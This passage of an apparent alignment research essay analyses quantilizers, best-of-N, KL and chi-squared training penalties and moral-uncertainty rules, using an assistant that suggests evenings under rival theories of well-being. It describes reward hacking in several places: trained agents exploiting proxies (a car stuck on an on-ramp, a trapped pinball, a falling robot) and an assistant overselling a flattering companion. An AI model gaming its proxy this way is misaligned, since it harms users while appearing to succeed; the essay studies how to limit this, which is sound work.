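We can apply Taylor's bound, which MIRI illustrates with cancer and the stock market, to theories of well-being by choosing the right cost function. For each theory, let the cost of an option be how far the theory rates it below the usual evening at home, or zero if it rates the option at least as good. In the evening example, no option has a cost on hedonism, and only the companion has a cost on the other two theories, 1 on the desire theory and 2 on the objective list theory. Under the base distribution, the expected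 costs on those two theories are therefore 0.02 and 0.04. A 0.1-quantilizer can multiply expected costs by at most ten. Here it reaches that limit, raising them to 0.2 and 0.4, because the companion has the highest proxy score and so becomes ten times as likely to be chosen.

These limits hold for all three theories because the ceiling on probabilities is a fact about how the assistant behaves and does not depend on what is good for people. So the assistant does not have to judge which theory is true, and the same limits hold for any theory philosophers have yet to propose.

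A quantilizer also doesn't need an exchange rate between theories of well-being, though most ways of combining them do. If we multiply every objective list score by four, the expected harm from ordinary actions and from the quantilizer both become four times as large, so the quantilizer's is still at most ten times the other. This is the best reason to use a quantilizer when we don't know what well-being is.

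But the limit is relative to the base distribution, and ten times a large loss can be very large. If a third of the population spent their evenings with a companion, a quantilizer with q at one third or lower would suggest nothing else and still satisfy the limit. The limit also applies only to a single choice, while an assistant makes a suggestion every night, which creates further problems.

### Choosing how selective to be

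Limiting losses does not necessarily leave people better off on average. The table gives the chance of each suggestion at several settings, and then the average score on each theory.

| Setting | Home | Friend | Companion | Choir | Pleasure | Desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 60% | 37% | 2% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| q = 0.5 | 20% | 74% | 4% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
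| q = 0.4 | 0% | 92.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| q = 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

At q = 0.5, every theory's average is about twice its value under imitation. Nearly all of the gain comes from replacing evenings at home with calls to a friend, which all three theories favour. At q = 0.4, the quantilizer never chooses an evening at home, and all three averages are higher again. So all three theories favour lowering q at least to 0.4.

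Below q = 0.4, the theories stop agreeing. There are no more evenings at home to replace, so lowering q further replaces calls to a friend with the companion and the choir, in a ratio of two to one. Pleasure keeps rising. The desire average falls, though at q = 0.1 it is still above its level under imitation. The objective list average drops below its level under imitation at about q = 0.15 and is slightly negative by q = 0.1. A hedonist would therefore want a lower q than a desire theorist or a list theorist. The designer doesn't have to choose a theory for each suggestion, but still has to favour one when setting q.

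The quantilizer treats the companion and the choir alike because both are rare and enjoyable. At q = 0.1, it makes each of them ten times as likely. Unlike a rule against unusual evenings, the quantilizer can still choose the choir, but it is twice as likely to choose the companion.

We can find the best value of q here only because the table lists every theory's scores. A real designer sees only the proxy, which rises from 0.65 to 1.10 as q goes from 0.4 to 0.1, while the objective list average falls from 0.30 to −0.02. *Embedded Agency* describes this danger more generally, as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

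### Benefits that the proxy misses

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when a quantilizer can guarantee good overall performance, not just limited losses. Carey splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which covers everything the designer left out. If U is predicted enjoyment and the true value is the score on some theory of well-being, I is the difference between them.

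The agent doesn't know I, but it has demonstrations by people. Carey assumes that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations, for some number k, because a teacher who forgets to mention a requirement will usually still respect it when showing how to do the task. Which strategy has the best guarantee then depends on the largest and smallest possible values of I.

- If I can never be greater than some number c, but can be as low as you like, a quantilizer is best. Its true value is, on average, at least its average U minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q.
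- If I can never be less than −c, but can be as high as you like, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or imitation. An optimizer gets at least the highest possible U minus c, and an imitator gets at least the average U of the demonstrations minus k.
- If I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee at all.

The upper limit matters because demonstrations can be acceptable on average only because a rare, enormous benefit makes up for harm that people do regularly. If the explicit reward does not capture that benefit, a quantilizer could repeat the harm without producing the benefit.

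For a theory of well-being, an upper limit of c on I means that no option is better for the user than its predicted enjoyment by more than c. In the evening example, c = 0 for the objective list theory, since no option scores higher on the list than on pleasure. The average gap, k, is 0.14. At q = 0.5 the guarantee is 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24, exactly what the quantilizer achieves. At q = 0.1 the guarantee is −0.32, while the actual average is −0.02. On the desire theory, calling a friend is better than its predicted enjoyment by 0.1. At q = 0.1 the formula multiplies this small excess by nine, which lowers the guarantee by 0.9.

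(Carey's formula subtracts amounts on one theory from amounts on the proxy, so it needs a common scale. Taylor's limit on losses does not.)

An evening can do a person much more good than its enjoyment suggests. Suppose that on one evening in a hundred, the user sits with a dying parent instead of staying at home. The visit has a predicted enjoyment of −2 and an objective list score of 20. Under imitation, the average list score rises from 0.12 to 0.32. But the visit is at the bottom of the proxy ranking, so a quantilizer with any q up to 0.99 never suggests it. The quantilizer's list average at its best setting remains 0.30, so imitation is now better on the list than any amount of quantilizing. The limit on losses still holds, because a missed visit doesn't count as a loss compared with the usual evening.

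A single evening presumably has limits in both directions. If so, the quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but Carey's proof that it is the best guarantee does not apply, because the proof requires that I can be made as low as necessary. A designer would also need to know c, the most by which an evening can be better than it feels, and it is hard to see how anyone could work that out.

A similar problem arises when ordinary actions have large consequences. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly if the base distribution contains many actions with very high or very low value. Suppose half of people's ordinary choices improve their lives by 100 and half make them worse by 100. The average is zero, so imitation does no net harm, but the expected harm, ignoring the gains, is 50. The limit on expected harm for a 0.1-quantilizer is then 500, and since no choice can do more than 100 in harm,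 the limit rules out nothing. This could matter more for an assistant that advises people on careers or marriages than for one that suggests what to do tonight.

### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which a designer's proxy leaves something out. The quantilizers learned by copying only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

In the first game, Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley between two hills as quickly as possible. Carey played 901 demonstration rounds by hand. The proxy was how far right the car was, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In the second, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling. Carey and a student volunteer recorded about 3,800 demonstrations in around four hours. The proxy was how far the robot leaned forward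 at the ankle, and the trained agent leaned forward and fell over. The third was an Atari game, Video Pinball, with 380 demonstrations from an existing dataset. The proxy was the game's own score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely, as the trained agent did.

The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the optimizer in all three games. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, which is true only if imitation isn't one of the baselines.

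The pattern also doesn't match the theory. A quantilizer should have done best in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three in which the implicit reward has an upper limit (the penalty can only lower the score). One possible reason for the mismatch is the small amount of pinball data. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about four rounds for pinball, compared with 38 for Hopper. Carey also points out that the quantilizers only approximate the distribution that the theorems describe.

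Hopper resembles the evening example in one respect. Among the human players, leaning forward went with better hopping, so the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy were also good ones. The proxy led to falling over only when an agent maximized it. This is some evidence that a quantilizer can benefit from a proxy that is reliable for ordinary behaviour and misleading beyond it, though it comes from one game, with five training runs for each method.

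### Quantilizers for language models

A quantilizer built on a language model can use samples the model generates instead of a list of every possible action and its probability, which nobody could write for a chatbot that can produce any sentence. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, therefore now looks too pessimistic in describing the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could practically build.

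Developers already use best-of-N, in which a language model writes N responses to a request, a reward model (a second model that predicts how much people will like a response) scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that this works well for a suitable N but badly when N is too large, because the search finds responses that the reward model overrates. They propose penalizing a policy for making responses more than M times as likely as the original model does. They prove that the best policy under this penalty samples from the original model's top 1/M of responses, as ranked by the reward model. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they do not cite Taylor and seem to have reached it independently.

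A quantilizer is also easy to run. An assistant can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by generating N responses, keeping the best tenth and returning one of those at random. The probability of any event then differs by at most 1/N from its probability under an exact quantilizer.

The evening example shows how quantilizing differs from best-of-N. If the assistant draws ten evenings from the base distribution and suggests the most enjoyable one, it suggests the companion about 18% of the time, much like a 0.1-quantilizer. With 100 draws, best-of-N suggests the companion 87% of the time, because the companion is very likely to be among the draws and is always the most enjoyable option. An assistant that picks at random from the top ten of the 100 still suggests it only about 20% of the time. More computing power lets this assistant approximate a quantilizer more accurately without making it optimize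 harder.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that a response is better than one from the original model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error in a similar way, as the chance that it puts two typical responses in the wrong order. Call this error ε. Compared with any target policy you might like to match, their quantilizer's shortfall in win rate is, up to a constant factor, at most

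E + Mε + 1/N.

The first term, E, is the part of the target policy's probability that lies above M times the original model's. It is large if the target puts much of its probability on responses that the original model hardly ever gives. The second term reflects how much selection can increase errors. Since no response becomes more than M times as likely, errors become at most M times as common.

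We can calculate these terms for the evening example, which is not one of theirs. Predicted enjoyment and the objective list rank two ordinary evenings in opposite orders only when exactly one of them is a companion evening, so ε is about 4%. Suppose the target is an assistant that always suggests calling a friend. Ordinary people do that 37% of the time, so E is zero once M reaches 2.7, and the error term is then about 0.11. If the target always suggests the choir, E reaches zero only when M is 100, and the error term is then about 3.9, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The choir is too rare for mild selection to reach reliably with this proxy.

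Win rate is attractive for theories of well-being because it uses only the order of the options, so it needs no common scale. But it ignores how bad the worst options are. On the objective list, a suggestion from the 0.1-quantilizer beats an ordinary evening about 67% of the time, counting ties as half, a clear improvement on the 50% that imitation scores. Yet its average list score is −0.02, against 0.12 for imitation, because one suggestion in five is the companion. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small error in ordering does not guarantee a high average reward, but they think win rate is often the more natural measure when people only compare pairs of responses. It seems the wrong measure for someone worried about rare but serious harm to users.

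The best method also depends on the choice of measure. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Audrey Huang and several co-authors, uses average reward and recommends a different restraint, a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. This divergence is another measure of how far a distribution has moved, and it is especially sensitive to large increases in the probability of rare responses. Sriraman and Block prove that when win rate is the measure, the penalty method's shortfall can be any multiple of the quantilizer's.

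### A few bits of optimization

Some critics think a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a length limit on its plans. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs. A particular plan that takes n bits to write down turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ does roughly as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, in a fixed pseudo-random list of plans, about one in 2ⁿ is good enough for the quantilizer to choose, and a maximizer can identify the first of these by its position in the list, which takes about n bits. So the two perform about equally well, and safety researchers had already considered limiting what an AI system can output and found it unsatisfactory.

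The argument seems right about random programs, but they make a poor base distribution. Almost all random commands to a coffee-making robot would leave it twitching on the floor. To get any coffee, q has to be extremely small, and the corresponding n is then large enough to describe a dangerous plan. If people instead operate the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer over their attempts makes good coffee with q = 0.25. By the critics' measure, this is two bits of optimization, which is enough to choose among four human attempts but not to invent a plan no human would try. In the evening example, a 0.1-quantilizer has about 3.3 bits, enough to choose among ten evenings that someone like the user might have had anyway.

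This reply depends almost entirely on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. The obvious candidate is a language model that imitates people, but it has learned from unkind and careless people as well as thoughtful ones. Asked to act like a good adviser, it may imitate someone who only believes they are one. The more selective the quantilizer is, the more we need to trust the base distribution. An imitator would rarely take an action that people take once in a thousand evenings, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could take it every time.

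Delegation is another case where the base distribution matters. An agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way of doing well enough. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if people would find such delegation bizarre. *Embedded Agency* notes, however, that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. And for an assistant that suggests how to spend the evening, delegation isn't bizarre. Many people already let a video feed decide what they watch, and if the feed maximizes viewing time, an assistant that suggests watching it is delegating to a maximizer.

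## The case for conservative policy updates in training

Quantilizers apply restraint when picking a suggestion, but developers more often apply it earlier, by limiting how far training can move a model from where it started. Taylor's bound for quantilizers limits how much harm can grow, regardless of what is good for people. The corresponding theorem for training can guarantee an improvement, but only if the proxy correlates strongly enough with what is good for people, and the required correlation rises as the assistant becomes more selective.

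### Limits on each step and on the total distance

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so this score is the proxy.

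The last stage of training consists of many small updates. Each update relies on answers that the current model has just produced, which are a poor guide to how a very different model would do. A trust region is the set of models close enough to the current one for these answers to be a good enough guide. The algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps updates roughly inside such a region by clipping. It compares the probability of each answer under the new model with its probability under the previous one. With a clipping limit of 20%, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not improve the training objective any further.

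Clipping makes training more stable, but it does not keep a model near its starting point, because it compares each new policy only with the previous one. If an assistant suggests the flattering companion 2% of the time and each update raises that rate by a fifth, it will suggest the companion more than half the time after 18 updates.

To limit the total distance, developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from a fixed reference model, typically the one that came out of the imitation stage. Write γ(a) for the reference model's probability of an action and P(a) for the new policy's. Training then tries to maximize

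average proxy under P − β × KL, where KL = the sum over actions of P(a) × ln(P(a)/γ(a)).

The number β is the price of moving away. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so proxy(a) − β ln(P(a)/γ(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

P(a) = γ(a) × exp(proxy(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score.

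The table applies this formula to the evening example, with predicted enjoyment as the proxy.

| β | Home | Friend | Companion | Choir | Pleasure | Desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 37% | 2% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 56% | 39% | 4% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 51% | 40% | 8% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 24% | 3% | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.31 |
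| 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 82% | 2% | 2.53 | −0.73 | −1.57 |

Even the gentlest training makes things worse on the objective list. At β = 4/3, a KL penalty reaches the same average pleasure as the quantilizer with q = 0.4, which is 0.65, but the desire average is 0.13 instead of 0.54 and the list average is −0.10 instead of 0.30. The quantilizer makes the friend and the companion each 2.5 times as likely. The KL-penalized policy makes the companion 7 times as likely and the friend only 1.07 times, because its probabilities depend on how much more enjoyable the companion is, not just on its rank.

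A designer could reduce this problem by replacing each proxy score with its percentile among ordinary options. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) do this for their analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. With this change, no action could become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before, a limit much like the quantilizer's.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes the companion more heavily than KL divergence does. Always calling the friend has a KL divergence of 1.0 from the base distribution and a chi-squared divergence of 1.7. For always suggesting the companion, the figures are 3.9 and 49. The penalty for the companion is therefore about four times the penalty for the friend under KL, but 29 times under chi-squared.

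### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. Average speed, for example, seems a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. The paper calls a score an r-correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Outside those, the score and the true reward can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, a car trained to raise average speed stops permanently on the on-ramp, which lets highway traffic flow faster but keeps the drivers behind it from ever reaching work.

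Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that the true reward changes by at least

r·m − √(1 − r²) × √(X − m²).

- r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy.
- m is how much training has raised the average proxy score, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy.
- X is the chi-squared divergence. For each action, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, subtract 1 and square the result. X is the average of these squares under the base policy.

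The answer is in standard deviations of the true reward. The formula comes from splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The first part gains exactly r·m. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and how it shifts depends on the policy changes that did not raise the proxy, which have size √(X − m²). In the worst case, those changes add probability exactly where the remainder is low, and the loss is √(1 − r²)·√(X − m²).

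Laidlaw and colleagues had proved an earlier bound, (m − √((1 − r²)X))/r. The newer bound is the exact worst case, but both bounds reach zero at the same correlation, r = √(1 − m²/X), so they guarantee that a policy does no harm under the same condition.

### One theory as the proxy, another as the truth

Neither paper discusses well-being, but we can apply the theorem to it by using one theory's measure of well-being as the proxy and another's as the true value. Suppose an assistant measures pleasure perfectly, but a desire theory is true. Then r is the correlation between pleasure and desire satisfaction across the evenings that the base policy produces. Suppose also that pleasure follows a normal distribution and that the assistant picks at random from the most pleasant fraction of those evenings.

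| Selection | m | X | r needed for no loss | Worst case at r = 0.5 | Straight-line case at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.798 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.12 | +0.40 |
| Top tenth | 1.755 | 9 | 0.81 | −1.23 | +0.88 |
| Top hundredth | 2.665 | 99 | 0.96 | −6.97 | +1.33 |

Selecting the top tenth of evenings makes each of them ten times as likely and reduces the probability of the others to zero, so X = 0.1 × (10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 1)² = 9. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so m² = 3.08 and √(X − m²) = √5.92 = 2.43. If r = 0.5, the guarantee is 0.88 − 0.87 × 2.43 = −1.23, which permits a large loss. If r = 0.9, it is 1.58 − 0.44 × 2.43 = 0.52, so a gain is certain. The guarantee is zero at r = √(1 − 3.08/9) = 0.81.

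These are worst cases. With r = 0.5, they require desire satisfaction to rise steadily with pleasure through the lower nine tenths of evenings, then drop by about 3.6 standard deviations exactly where the assistant starts selecting. On Alexander's rail map, the lines would split at that point. If the relationship is a straight line instead, as in Lewis's ellipse, the average gain is r·m, and harder selection helps at any positive correlation. The theorem has to allow for both possibilities because the correlation alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

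In the evening example, the correlation between pleasure and desire satisfaction is only 0.08. Including the companion on the menu makes the correlation between pleasure and the objective list negative, so predicted enjoyment does not count as a correlated proxy on the list theory. Predicted enjoyment would count if the companion were not on the menu, but the theorem covers only policies limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes. If a designer measured the correlation before companions existed, the guarantee would therefore apply only to an assistant that never suggested one.

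To estimate r, a designer could score a sample of ordinary evenings on both theories. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest computing a standard confidence interval and using its lower end to be cautious. If 100 evenings gave a correlation of 0.85, the 95% interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.90, so the designer could not be confident that choosing from the top tenth was safe. If 300 evenings gave the same correlation, the designer could be. Whether the theories correlate this strongly in ordinary life is an empirical question.

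Forecasting errors also matter, because no assistant measures pleasure perfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned score's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the target's variance, its correlation with the target is at least 1 − ε. Better data can therefore raise the correlation between predicted and actual enjoyment, but it can't make two theories of well-being agree.

### Five simulated tasks

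Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on five tasks in which optimizing a proxy causes harm. One was the traffic simulator. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage lockdowns cause, and in a simulation of a diabetes patient, it prioritized saving money on insulin. In a chatbot task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one provided the true reward. In the fifth task, a robot that had to water tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, where it saw all the tomatoes as watered. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

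| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

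Without a penalty, training made every policy worse than the one it started from. Training with a chi-squared penalty improved the policy on all five tasks, although in the pandemic simulator the improvement was only about a ninth of what training on the true reward achieved. For the chatbot, the chi-squared and KL penalties produced similar median results, but the KL penalty was less reliable. When another language model compared the trained chatbots with the original, those trained with a chi-squared penalty won between 52% and 54% of the time, while one of the five trained with a KL penalty won only 12% of the time.

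A penalty on actions compares the two policies' choices in each situation, while a penalty on occupancy also compares how often each policy gets into that situation. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the original in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that over many steps, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

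An assistant that makes a suggestion every night faces the same problem. Suppose each evening has a 1% chance of starting a companion habit that the user never gives up, and training raises the chance to 2%. The KL divergence for one such evening is only about 0.004. Yet over 50 evenings, training raises the chance that the user has picked up the habit from 39% to 64%. A penalty on occupancy would reflect this increase, because the user spends far more evenings in the habit after training.

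Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies on the same five tasks to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows. This greatly improved the worst case, from about −19,600 standard deviations with the earlier method to −268 in traffic, and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the chatbot. The worst case was still negative on all five tasks, so the theorem didn't guarantee an improvement on any of them. The true reward nevertheless improved on all five, which is some evidence that the worst case is far too pessimistic for tasks like these. But the more cautious policies earned less true reward than the earlier method's in traffic (−750 against −666), for the chatbot (16.32 against 16.51) and with the tomatoes (8.24 against 9.10).

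The choice of r mattered. In the pandemic simulator, assuming r = 0.7 gave a true reward of −11.0, compared with −12.0 for the starting policy, but assuming r = 0.1 gave −18.5. In theory, setting r too cautiously should at worst leave the policy where it started. The drop probably reflects errors in the second neural network that the method uses to estimate how far the policy has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they chose the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. A designer who could measure true reward would not need a proxy.

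The results were better when Liu, Sun and Zheng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that are never negative. The worst case then rose above zero in traffic (0.20) and in the pandemic simulator (0.65). An objective list theory could have this form, if we know what is on the list but not how much each item counts. But when the true reward included a feature that the proxy left out, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. A designer who forgot an item on the list could therefore lose the guarantee.

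### What developers do in 2026

The April 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun presents the KL-penalized objective as the standard way to train a language model on human preferences. It describes PPO as the dominant method in early large systems and still an important baseline for open-source ones. A newer alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's comparisons. It inverts the formula for P(a), so that the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become serves as its reward. DPO therefore relies on the same KL penalty.

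The correlation theorem still applies to a model trained this way, but its guarantee depends on X, which a KL penalty does not keep small. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may give even less protection. Penalizing actions instead of occupancy is less of a concern when a chatbot gives a single answer, because the two penalties are then equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to diverge once developers trained models over whole conversations or with tools. An assistant that learned from a year of evening conversations with the same user would be a clear case.

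According to the survey, the strength of the penalty can also materially affect how the final model behaves. A developer who does not know r has no theorem for choosing β.

### When more selection starts to hurt

Developers can find how much optimization is too much by testing several amounts. This is easiest with best-of-N, where raising N makes selection stronger without retraining. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

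Khalaf and colleagues try to explain this rise and fall. They prove that as selection on a proxy gets stronger, the average true reward changes direction at most once. It can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The result covers both best-of-N and the exponential formula behind the KL penalty, which are closely related. If N is 1 plus a random number from a Poisson distribution, best-of-N comes within 0.007 of the lowest KL divergence possible for the same average proxy score, at least when the scores are percentiles.

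The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which seems too general. Suppose that one evening in ten thousand is a reunion with childhood friends, with a pleasure score of 4 and an objective list score of 5. As N grows, the list average first rises because calls to a friend replace evenings at home. It then falls as evenings with the companion become the usual choice, and rises again after a few hundred draws as reunions start to appear, so it has two turning points. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy increases, which is the case for the original menu of four evenings.

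On that menu, the list average peaks at 0.19 when N = 3, the desire average peaks at 0.43 when N = 5, and the pleasure average never starts to fall. A designer who stopped at the earliest peak, N = 3, would still raise all three averages well above their levels under imitation, to 0.57 for pleasure, 0.39 for desire and 0.19 for the list.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune for finding a turning point in practice. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores.

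1. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1.
2. For any N, it uses the sample to estimate how the average true reward would change if N were slightly larger. For best-of-N, this is the integral of true reward × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) over all percentiles.
3. It searches for the N at which this change is zero, and rounds to a whole number.

The true scores can come from a slower, more expensive judge, since the developer needs them only once. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. They then chose among responses at random, with the highest-scoring response the most likely pick, and used the best setting for the amount of randomness. From about N = 50, this earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, some proxies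 conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for these the best setting was not to select at all.

Calibration is difficult for well-being because a designer has to use some theory to assign the sample's true scores, and the turning point then depends on that theory. The designer can avoid choosing a theory by calibrating separately for each one and stopping at the earliest peak, but this requires a way to measure well-being under all three.

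Yu and colleagues object to keeping a whole distribution close to the original, because this also holds back unusual responses that are better. They instead lower the score of each response that looks unfamiliar. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its error on a new response becomes the penalty. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On the harder reasoning problems, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best, with accuracy peaking at 22.9% and ending at 22.1%. That works when a model's typical answers are right more often than those a bad reward model scores highly. The same method would probably suggest another evening at home to a user who has long meant to join a choir.

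## The case for selecting on agreement instead of closeness to the ordinary

A penalty on unfamiliar suggestions keeps the user at home because it counts against any rare option. The choir and the companion are both rare, but the choir scores above the usual evening on all three theories, while the companion scores below it on two. A designer who wants to avoid contested options could score every option on every theory and test for disagreement directly.

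*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, proposes that AI systems draw on several theories of well-being instead of choosing one, on the expectation that their elements will support each other. In its account, virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which bring satisfaction and happiness. But the companion provides the pleasure without the rest, so an assistant also needs a rule for cases where the elements conflict.

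### Three rules

A unanimity rule lets the assistant suggest an option only if every theory rates it above the usual evening. Only the friend and the choir pass. All three theories also rank the choir above the friend, so applying the same rule to those two leaves the choir.

A worst-score rule ranks options by the lowest of their three scores and picks the top one. The lowest scores are 0 for home, 0.4 for the friend, −2 for the companion and 1.0 for the choir, so this rule picks the choir too.

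A deferral rule lets the assistant settle whatever the theories agree on and leaves the rest to the user. The assistant can rule out home and the friend, because every theory ranks the choir above both, but it has to ask the user to choose between the choir and the companion. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a similar policy of "guiding—not deciding". If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons instead of answering. But OpenAI applies this policy to high-stakes personal decisions, and one evening with a chatbot probably wouldn't count.

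Asking the user also draws attention to the companion, which people like this user rarely choose unprompted. If the user picked the companion one time in ten when asked, and the choir otherwise, the averages would be 1.65 for pleasure, 0.98 for desire and 0.70 for the objective list, all far above their levels under imitation. The objective-list average would fall below its level under imitation only if the user picked the companion more than about 29% of the time.

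Requiring every theory to rank an option higher is slightly too strict. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss Bob, who can walk home by either of two equally long routes. One passes great architecture that he knows he won't enjoy. Hedonism ranks the routes equally, so the strict rule would not allow an assistant to suggest the beautiful one, even though it might be better for Bob and no theory ranks it lower. Their Dominance principle avoids this problem by favouring one option over another if some of the theories a person takes seriously rank it higher and all the others rank the two equally.

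### Hedging between theories

Dominance does not settle choices where the theories conflict, and MacAskill and colleagues argue for hedging in those cases. They imagine Rebecca, who thinks a good life is equally likely to consist of pleasure or of self-realization. She can choose a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with one fewer cocktail on the beach than the first and one fewer morning of contemplation than the second. It seems clear that she should take the middle path, although she knows it is not the best life on either theory. Someone who followed only the theory they found most likely would never choose it.

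The worst-score rule picks Rebecca's middle path, but some voting systems do not. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* tests a system in which each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The theories learn to vote tactically, putting all their votes on their favourite actions, so a good compromise that is no theory's favourite may have no chance of winning.

Hedging can mean weighing possible gains against possible losses, rather than protecting the worst score. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Charlie is fairly confident of hedonism but takes an objective list theory seriously, and an experience machine would make his life only slightly more pleasant. They think plugging in would be too risky because the gain is small and the possible loss is large. That judgement could change if the machine offered far more pleasure or if Charlie were nearly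 certain of hedonism. When theories share a scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend weighting each theory by its probability and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

The worst-score rule ignores those probabilities, so a theory with a 1% chance of being true counts as much as one with a 98% chance. Suppose a designer takes the evening scores at face value, gives hedonism a probability of p and splits the rest equally between the other two theories. Expected value then favours the companion if p is above about 63%, while the worst-score rule picks the choir whatever p is. Expected value seems the better guide for someone choosing only for themselves. But for an assistant that advises millions of people with different views about the good life, a rule that does not depend on its designer's confidence in hedonism has some merit.

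*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) explores a method between these two, which treats theories as negotiators. For each option, the method takes every theory's gain over a "disagreement point" (the outcome if negotiations fail), raises it to the power of that theory's probability, and multiplies the results. The option with the highest product wins. In one of the paper's examples, two theories rate three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the compromise wins whenever the first theory's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

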